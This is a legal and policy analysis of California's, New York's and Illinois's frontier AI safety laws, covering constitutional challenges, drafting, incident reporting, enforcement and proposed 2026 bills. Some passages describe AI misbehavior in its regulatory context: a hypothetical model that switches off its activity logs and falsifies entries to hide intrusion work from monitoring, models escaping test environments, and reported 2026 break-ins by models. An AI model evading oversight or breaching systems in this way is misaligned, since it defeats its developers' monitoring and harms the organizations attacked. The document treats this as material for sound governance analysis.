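California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere, and producers estimated that compliance would raise farm production costs by 9.2 percent. They conceded that the law did not discriminate, but asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere.

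All nine justices refused to adopt the proposed rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the older cases behind it concerned protectionist pricing laws, such as a New York requirement that distillers charge no more in New York than in other states. He added that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behavior beyond the state's borders. But the Court did not overrule *Edgar*. It distinguished Proposition 12 because the law reaches only pork that companies choose to sell in California.

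The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four, but the five did not agree on why.

| Justices | Can judges weigh costs and benefits like these? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the suit |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the suit continue |

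Six justices thought judges could weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits, and five thought the burden was plausibly substantial. California won because only four held both views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's position matters most for AI laws. She accepted that the burden was plausibly substantial but objected that nobody can weigh a moral interest in the treatment of animals against dollars. A state would defend a frontier safety law as a way to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts routinely compare with money. She might therefore find an AI law easier to balance, and a developer's challenge could get further than the pork producers' did. The producers also lost on their complaint alone, before anyone had presented evidence, so a company with better facts about its costs might do better.

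### Andreessen Horowitz's argument and the replies

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) sets out the industry's case against state frontier laws at length. Perault and Ramaswamy write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, and argue that AI developers lack the choices that pork producers had in *Ross*. Four justices in that case stressed that the producers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California, or leave its market.

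On this account, an AI developer cannot easily do the same. Its safety policy covers a whole model, so it cannot write one for New York alone. It may also be unable to leave the state. Some developers release open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and cannot control where other people run them. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Perault and Ramaswamy conclude that a developer in Seattle could become liable because a stranger used its model in New York, even if the developer had forbidden that use. Many AI products are also free, so their developers have no price to raise to recover the cost of complying.

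They also doubt the local benefits. In their view, paperwork has no proven connection to safety, a malicious developer could follow every procedure, and small companies would divert staff from more ordinary safety problems.

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, gives the main reply. Around 2000, courts sometimes struck down state internet laws because websites could not tell where their visitors were. Companies can now locate users and vary their services by state. The essay cites as support *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites. It concludes that differences between state laws are not in themselves a constitutional injury.

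That argument is convincing for chatbots but less so for frontier models. A company can switch off a feature in Illinois, but it cannot train a model differently for Illinois or recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Paxton* was also a First Amendment case, so applying it to the Commerce Clause is an inference. Disclosure laws are simpler to defend because they don't require a developer to change its product, and it doesn't need a separate New York framework if one document satisfies every state.

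The concern for startups also applies only weakly to the laws states have passed. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might regard giving a product away as a favored way of doing business, which the dormant Commerce Clause does not protect. They answer that, on that view, New York could end free access to AI for the whole country. A duty to publish a safety plan seems unlikely to do that.

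Companies have a stronger case when a state regulates conduct directly. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against a Minnesota drug-pricing law because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside the state. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), an industry legal memo, quotes the court's view that such a law can fail even if it doesn't discriminate against interstate commerce. The memo argues that other laws directly regulating out-of-state conduct are vulnerable too. Courts in California, New York and Illinois don't have to follow the Eighth Circuit, and a disclosure rule doesn't set prices. A rule on how developers train models would be more vulnerable to this reasoning.

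A company could also compare AI to transport, where courts have been stricter with state rules. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* similarly argues that AI involves interstate commerce much more than earlier technologies did. But the same mudguards could not satisfy both Illinois and Arkansas, whereas a developer can publish the same framework in both states. The comparison would be stronger if states set incompatible requirements for the models themselves.

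### Two rules under the balancing test

Suppose one state requires any developer that offers a frontier model to its residents to publish a safety framework. Suppose another caps the amount of computing developers can use for AI research, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little human help.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the *Pike* test would treat the framework law and the research cap. If ten developers each spend $2 million a year on their frameworks, the burden is $20 million a year. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage inside the state. The framework law would then be worth its cost if it cut the yearly chance of disaster by at least 0.02 percentage points. If the research cap cost developers $10 billion a year in delayed work, it would have to cut that chance by at least 10 percentage points. The calculation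 includes only damage inside the state because *Pike* counts local benefits. A small state would therefore get little credit for protecting the rest of the country.

Real judges would have no such figures. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) say in *The Evidence Gap* that courts almost never have the data to do this balancing well. For a modest disclosure law, that uncertainty favors the state, because the challenger has to prove the burden clearly exceeds the benefit. Similarly, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, out-of-state costs are often justified, and courts should intervene only when those costs clearly exceed what residents gain. For the cap, however, the burden would be obvious and the benefit would depend on a disputed forecast.

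The cap has a worse problem at the second step of the analysis, because the research may happen entirely in other states. The problem's seriousness depends on the developer's link to the regulating state.

| Developer's link to the state | Duty to publish a framework | Cap on research computing |
|---|---|---|
| Does its research there | Probably valid | Within the state's territory, but open to challenge on its costs |
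| Offers a model there, does its research elsewhere | Probably valid | Doubtful |
| Neither | Doubtful | Almost certainly invalid |

Proposition 12 would give a state only partial support in defending the cap in the middle row. It also made access to a market depend on what producers did elsewhere, but it applies only to the pork that enters California. A farmer can go on confining pigs whose meat goes to Ohio. A cap on all of a company's research would be like banning a farmer's compliant pork because of those other pigs. Banning only the models that came out of research above the limit would be a closer parallel and easier to defend, but it would still allow the dangerous research itself.

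A developer with no customers, staff or computers in the state could rely on *Edgar*. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* notes that limits on a state's reach come from several parts of the Constitution, so the developer would have other arguments even if a judge read the Commerce Clause narrowly. The state's best answer would be that an AI system that escaped from a laboratory in Texas could do damage anywhere. But under an old rule repeated in *Ross*, a state may prosecute an outsider for acts elsewhere only if the acts were intended to cause harm within the state and did cause it. The cap would fail this test because it would punish a company for creating a risk of harm that it had neither intended nor caused.

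A state can avoid most of the constitutional risk by capping only the computing done in its own data centers. Developers would then move the work out of state, so the law would probably survive a challenge but do little for safety.

### When a safety report is compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak. If a state requires a developer to write and publish a safety framework, the developer can challenge the requirement as compelled speech. Whether the challenge succeeds depends largely on which test the court applies.

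| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own product | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech, including opinions on public issues | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

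*Zauderer* concerned a lawyer whose advertisement didn't mention that clients who lost might still owe court costs. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, has since applied the *Zauderer* test beyond deceptive advertising. In 2019 it let Berkeley require cellphone shops to post a notice about radio-frequency exposure.

The same court, however, sided with the company in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a challenge to a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The judges held that these provisions probably forced companies to express opinions on contested political subjects, applied strict scrutiny and ruled that they should be blocked. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court objected to making online businesses assess and report whether their services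 might expose children to harmful content. Developers would cite both rulings against a law that requires them to assess catastrophic risks.

A state could answer that a framework describes the company's own testing, and that whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen is a technical question. This argument works for test results and security measures. It is weaker when a law requires a developer to predict how likely its models are to escape control, because experts disagree about that likelihood and the prediction is partly an opinion.

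The most direct ruling on AI disclosure so far comes from xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He reasoned that the summaries give consumers information they are "entitled to consider when choosing their model" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He found that xAI had not shown the law was likely to regulate non-commercial speech. He also thought *Central Hudson* fit better than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and concluded that the law was likely constitutional. But he wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026).

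His consumer reasoning is harder to apply to frontier safety. Someone choosing a chatbot to draft emails may care what data went into it, but most of the people a safety framework protects from an engineered pandemic are not customers. A state would have to defend its law as a public-safety measure and hope the court still treated the framework as commercial speech.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad decision could nullify transparency laws already in force and future ones. A ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but it would bind those in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. In July 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), written with 28 scholars and civil society groups, supported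 the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief, which argues that AI companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) makes a practical point: xAI has already complied with AB 2013 without apparent harm and has not identified a concrete burden.

California's climate laws offer a useful comparison. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. The *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California left both laws in force. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during an appeal but let SB 253 go ahead. It did not explain why, but the judges may have been more comfortable with reports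 of measurements than with reports of predicted risks, and an AI safety framework contains some of each.

### Drafting choices that lower the risk

A drafter has to trade the risk of a speech challenge against the risk of a commerce challenge. A disclosure duty burdens commerce only lightly but invites a First Amendment challenge. A duty to run a test or secure model weights mainly regulates conduct, so the First Amendment objection is weaker, but the rule interferes more with how the company operates in other states.

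The safest trigger is deployment in the state. A statute could cover a developer that "makes a frontier model available to people in this state or authorizes someone else to do so". The second half covers developers that sell through a partner, but not a developer whose model someone else brought into the state in violation of its terms. This trigger misses models that developers use only internally, and some of the worst accidents could involve those models. California can add a second trigger for models developed within its borders, because so much frontier research takes place there. A state without any AI laboratories can't reach unreleased models this way, but it can ask a company that already does business there to disclose its policy on internal use.

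To treat companies equally, a state mostly needs to avoid favoring local ones. Legislators often want a new law to create local jobs, but requiring companies to hire in-state auditors, store records in the state or use its data centers would give a challenger the easy argument from *Pike*. An exemption for small companies is fine if it depends on revenue or computing and applies wherever the company is. Legislators should also avoid describing the bill as a way to help local firms compete, because a challenger's lawyers will quote them.

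Findings written into the statute give judges some of the evidence they would otherwise lack. Useful findings would describe harm that the state's own residents could suffer, cite documented incidents in which models left their test environments, estimate the cost of compliance, and explain why a milder rule would not be enough. They should not present the law as a substitute for national legislation. Perault and Ramaswamy already cite such statements as evidence that states want to govern the national market. Findings also carry some risk, because a judge may weigh a precise estimate of benefits against the costs. A state can accept that risk for a cheap disclosure rule, and it would need the evidence anyway to defend an expensive restriction on research.

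Disclosure rules should require facts. "List the tests you ran for biological risk, with dates and results" is easier to defend than "explain whether your model is safe for society". The statute should define catastrophic risk by deaths or property damage, so that the company doesn't have to take a position on what counts. It should also let developers add context and withhold trade secrets and security details. Akerman, a law firm, compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities regulation because the bill requires developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't classify models or outputs as good or bad. Incident reports are even easier to defend because they describe events that have already happened. Where publication seems legally risky, the state can accept a confidential filing, but that is still compelled speech, and it gives up the public scrutiny that would embarrass a company with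 a weak framework.

Finally, a legislature can use a severability clause to tell courts to keep the rest of a statute if they strike down part of it. The clause helps only if the remaining duties can work without the missing one. After ruling against the content reports in *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit left a lower court to decide whether the rest of the law could stand. Suppose a state required auditors to check whether a company had followed its *published* framework. If a court struck down the duty to publish, the auditors would have nothing to check. The drafter can prevent this by putting each developer's duty to adopt and follow a written framework in one section, and the duty to publish it in another.

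## Choosing the content: the California, New York and Illinois laws compared

A state that wants a frontier safety law can copy California's, New York's or Illinois's, which share most of their wording. Each requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. None sets a level of safety that a model has to reach or lets officials block a release because a model is dangerous. The main differences are that Illinois requires yearly outside audits, New York gives its regulator broader power to write rules, and California gives developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents.

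### What the three laws require

The table follows the statutes as published in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026 version) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California's start date comes from Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

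| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Size test for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
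| Safety framework | Write, follow, publish; review every year | Same, but described "in detail" | Same, from 2028 |
| Publication at release | Transparency report; large developers add risk assessments | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
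| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff | None in the act | For safety staff |
| Responsible agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
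| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |

In all three states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

The casualty and damage figures are half of the definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must also come from a model that does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
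- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in a company's share value. A hack that cut a bank's market value by $5 billion but did little other damage would therefore fall outside the definition.

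The laws sort companies into two tiers. Anyone who starts training a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer, with a few light duties. A frontier developer that also meets the revenue test is a large frontier developer and has to do much more. For example, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries matter because developers may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

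The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles a model that tries to get around oversight. But the statutes mostly let the developer decide how to address these topics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that California made outside evaluation optional and only asks developers to disclose whether they used it.

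The framework is binding because the law requires the developer to comply with it. If a developer promises to withhold any model that could help a novice make a pathogen until its safeguards have passed a specified test, releasing the model early would break the law. A developer that promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards" would be very hard to fine. Developers could also weaken a promise that had become inconvenient, provided they published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore rewards developers for drafting their frameworks cautiously at least as much as for building their models cautiously.

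Whistleblower protection has a similar limit. The California and Illinois laws protect "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrowing to late amendments. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. Covered employees get extra help, because once they show that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York's act has no whistleblower provision and leaves employees to the state's general labor law.

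New York's regulator has the most room to adapt. It can write regulations to implement the act and consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as what a company must disclose after an incident. California's emergency office can make rules only about which federal standards it will accept in place of its own incident reporting. New York also kept the scope clause that Perault and Ramaswamy criticized, which covers models that merely operate in the state. A legislature copying New York should adopt the rulemaking power but omit that clause.

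### How three states arrived at one text

In 2024, before any of these laws passed, State Senator Scott Wiener got a stronger bill, SB 1047, through the California legislature. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to CSIS, the bill also placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, and the shutdown requirement was among its most controversial parts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. One of his objections was that it focused on the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

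Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report focused on transparency and outside testing of models. Senator Scott Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, moving through the legislature, and on July 9 he expanded it to follow the report's "trust, but verify" approach (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

For the "verify" half, that summer's version required independent audits starting in 2030, to give what a California Assembly committee analysis called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. By September lawmakers had removed the audits, one of several changes that a second Assembly analysis says were made "to address opposition concerns". They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead,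 the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature every year. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Lawmakers tightened one threshold, lowering the number of casualties that defines a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 has the same compute threshold, so his objection about smaller models evidently wasn't decisive. The main change was that a company could comply with SB 53 without giving up control over when to release a model.

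New York ended up with nearly the same content through a different process. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also defined covered models partly by a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it. They introduced the rewrite on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

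Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York revised its act to resemble California's. New York adopted California's definitions and dropped its ban on risky deployments, along with the audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts. It also lowered the fines first proposed. It kept its 72-hour deadline, as Hochul's signing memo had promised, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The act also created an office, funded by developers, to run the system.

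Illinois lawmakers then modeled SB 315 on the California and New York laws, Capitol News Illinois reported. The bill, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, combines California's whistleblower section with New York's registration scheme and penalties. Its new element is the audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states.

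From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside firm to audit it every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

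The Illinois audit is a check on broken promises. The auditor has to assess whether the developer has followed the statute and its own framework, but not whether that framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The attorney general and the emergency agency are also entitled only to the redacted report. A state that copies the audit could easily improve it by giving officials the right to read the full report in confidence.

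CSIS concludes from this history that the most demanding bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. That lesson is useful for passing a bill, but it also means that a state copying the shared text should expect modest effects, since lawmakers settled on duties that the leading companies already found acceptable.

A state that copies another's law may also copy its drafting errors, though this is a smaller risk. Illinois exempts whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under Section 30, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A judge would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but an employee deciding whether to report a boss may not want to depend on that.

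### A critical safety incident on a Monday

Developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define in the same four ways. The definition is narrow, as applying it to some plausible events shows.

| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No |
| A model escapes its test environment and copies files from another company's server | Probably not, unless it deceived its developer or did enormous damage |
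| A model escapes control and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Yes |
| A model tricks its developer's monitoring during real work, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Yes, even if nobody is hurt |
| The same trick during a test designed to provoke it | No |

In the fourth hypothetical event, staff at a large frontier developer discover at 10 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that a model they use internally has been switching off its own activity logs and writing false entries to hide the gaps. It was using the unlogged time to work on intrusion tools. The staff conclude that the model deceived them to get around monitoring and that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The model runs partly in New York.

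| Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 10 a.m., only if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Thursday, March 4, 10 a.m. | New York: the office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday, March 4, 10 a.m. | Illinois: the emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Tuesday, March 16 | California: the Office of Emergency Services |

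One report could serve for all three states. It needs the date of the incident, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and a note that the incident involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later. A sensible company would therefore send it to all three states on Thursday, so New York's deadline would in effect apply in California too.

The date could still be disputed. Suppose the staff saw suspicious gaps on Monday but did not reach a firm conclusion until Wednesday. Illinois counts the 72 hours from when the company learned enough to form a reasonable belief, arguably Monday. New York counts from a determination "or" from a reasonable belief, and doesn't make clear which applies if they fall on different days. California counts from discovery. A cautious lawyer would count from Monday in all three states. A state writing a new law should use the Illinois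 wording, because a company that could count from its own determination would have a reason to delay making one.

All three states exempt these reports from public-records laws and publish only anonymized annual summaries, which start in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The laws do not require the developer to stop using the model, and only the developer's own framework might do so.

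If the developer told nobody, it could face a first penalty of up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in all. That is a little more than two days' revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large, with annual revenue just over $500 million. If the same thing had happened on Monday, December 7, 2026, the developer would have had to report it only to California.

### A laboratory with no revenue

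The revenue test is meant to spare small companies, but it also spares rich ones that don't sell anything. For example, a laboratory with no products could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model with three times the threshold amount of computing. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because money from investors is not revenue.

| Duty | Laboratory with no revenue | Large frontier developer |
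|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff (California, Illinois) | Yes | Yes |
| Write, follow and publish a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish risk assessments at release | No | Yes |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
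| Register and pay fees (New York, Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor (Illinois, from 2028) | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties under the act | No | Yes |

The last row makes the first four harder to enforce. The laboratory has a legal duty to report an incident, but the penalty sections of all three acts apply only to large frontier developers. An employee who suffered retaliation in California could still sue, and an attorney general might try a general statute against unlawful business practices, though that would be a slow and uncertain way to enforce a 72-hour deadline.

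The basic facts that developers must disclose at release are also slight, including the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A laboratory that released nothing would not have to disclose even these. It could spend years on recursive self-improvement, and the states would learn of it only if the laboratory volunteered an incident report.

The laboratory could lose its exemption in three ways. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought control of it, their revenues would be counted together immediately, although a minority investment would not be enough. If the laboratory started selling access and earned $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in January 2028. Interest on its cash might also count as revenue, since none of the laws defines the term, but at 4 percent it would need more than $12.5 billion in the bank to pass $500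 million.

New York's original cost test would have covered this laboratory if the training run cost more than $100 million. But companies can argue about which expenses to count, and the cost of training a model of a given ability tends to fall. Revenue is simpler to verify. A state could apply the heavier duties to any frontier developer that meets either a revenue test or a spending test. This would still leave out the startups and universities that the threshold is meant to protect, because they don't spend $100 million on a training run.

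California may reconsider its definition of a large frontier developer. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition to cover "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with $5 billion is well resourced in any ordinary sense. The legislature would have to pass any change.

### Compliance and enforcement so far

Only California's law has been in force long enough for its effects to be observed, and most of the information it produces is confidential. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. That could mean that companies are complying, that the attorney general is not investigating closely, or that the frameworks are too loosely worded to violate. The first anonymized incident summary, due from January, may help a little, but a report of zero incidents would be ambiguous because the law defines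 incidents so narrowly.

New York has spent the autumn preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its oversight office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), made its first full-time hire in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The office put its registration system into operation on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported. These are encouraging signs, because a framework law is unlikely to achieve much unless the state pays people to read the frameworks. But one full-time employee is still very few for an office three months from the start date.

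Large developers must register with New York by January 1, 2027. They must name their owners (anyone with 5 percent or more, if the company is private), list their offices in the state, and give three contacts who can answer the state's questions. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) highlights fines of $1 million and $3 million. The specific penalty for failing to register is much lower, at $1,000 a day ($365,000 for a full year) plus any unpaid fees. The attorney general could argue that the larger fines also apply, because the registration statement is a document the act requires companies to transmit.

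New York has to publish the list of developers that have registered, and Illinois will do the same. Until now, outsiders have had to guess which companies consider themselves covered. A missing company will be easy to notice, and journalists can ask about it.

Hochul has also said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reported. The RAISE Act probably doesn't let DIGIT require such safeguards. Its rulemaking section covers rules that implement the existing duties or add reporting or publication requirements. Requiring a shutdown mechanism would do neither, so Hochul would most likely need a new statute.

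### Whether mandated transparency has changed conduct

The evidence so far suggests a small effect on what companies publish, but there is little sign of an effect on how they build and test models.

Much of the publishing that SB 53 requires began before the law. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry practice, and complained only that not all of them reported consistently. The law therefore mattered most for developers that lagged behind. *Introducing SB53 info*, written while the bill was pending, noted that no developer had a legal obligation to disclose and that xAI generally did not publish model cards, the documents that describe a model's risks and safeguards. xAI now has a framework, but SB 53 deserves at most part of the credit, because the company had published a draft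 in February 2025, before the law existed.

The effects of SB 53 are also hard to separate from those of other pressures on the same few companies. The European Union asks for similar frameworks, many of the developers made public commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House accord has been in place since September 2026. A company that improved its testing this year could have done so for any of these reasons, or because its own models had alarmed it.

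The incidents of 2026 are the best available test of SB 53, and it did poorly. Models broke into other organizations' systems, which is close to what the law's drafters had feared. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener called this a mistake. Under the law's definition, an incident is reportable only if it involves death, injury, vast damage or deception of the developer. The public learned about the break-ins largely because companies chose to disclose them. A reporting system that leaves out near misses can't warn a state before a catastrophe, which is its main purpose. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of close calls as well as crashes.

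*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, reasonably defends mandated transparency as "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A published promise is worth more if a court can enforce it than if the company can quietly drop it. If a developer released a model in breach of its framework, California would have a case that no state had before 2026. Fear of such a case may already be preventing breaches without anyone outside the companies knowing. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the penalty were larger than a day's revenue.

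OpenAI and Governor Newsom no longer seem to think SB 53 is enough. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, after the incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November his office set out next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

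## Raising the standard and enforcing it

Under the three frontier laws, companies decide how safe a model has to be, and the state mostly checks whether they keep their promises. A state that wants to decide for itself needs the power to stop a company that falls short and people who can judge the evidence. California has passed two laws that prepare for this, but officials there still can't set a safety level or shut a model down. Bills introduced on December 7, 2026, would let them do much of this. The proposals for outside evaluators and emergency orders look workable if the state pays for good staff. Limits on research would be much harder to set well, and harder still to enforce against a company that could move.

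### What is law and what is only proposed

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) and the Governor of California, SB 813 creates a system for approving independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire a verification organization or an auditor.

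A week later, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and carry out the auditor law by December 1, 2027. He also asked the agency whether to place verifiers inside laboratories, have them check companies' safety documents, require a "kill switch", and widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

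The agency answered on November 18 with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, prepared with the emergency office and four outside experts. It recommends new powers in all these areas and others, but it is only advice to the legislature. On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53, and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsor both bills.

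| Power | Signed law | Bill | November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| State minimum standards | None | AB 1 adds safety duties; SB 27 allows a minimum share of computing for reducing risk | Recommended |
| Outside verification | Approval system and registry | AB 1: state-assigned evaluators inside large developers | Recommended, with licenses |
| Reports on automated AI research | None specific to it | SB 27: monthly computing reports | Recommended |
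| Emergency orders to suspend a model | None | AB 1 | Recommended |
| Caps on research computing | None | SB 27 | Recommended |

AB 1 would also change who is covered. It defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue escapes the heaviest duties today but would have to comply under AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *RTFB*, a detailed commentary on both bills, that AB 1 also lowers the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations.

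New York also has a follow-up bill, S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. The state's two-year legislative session ends on December 31, so the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by then.

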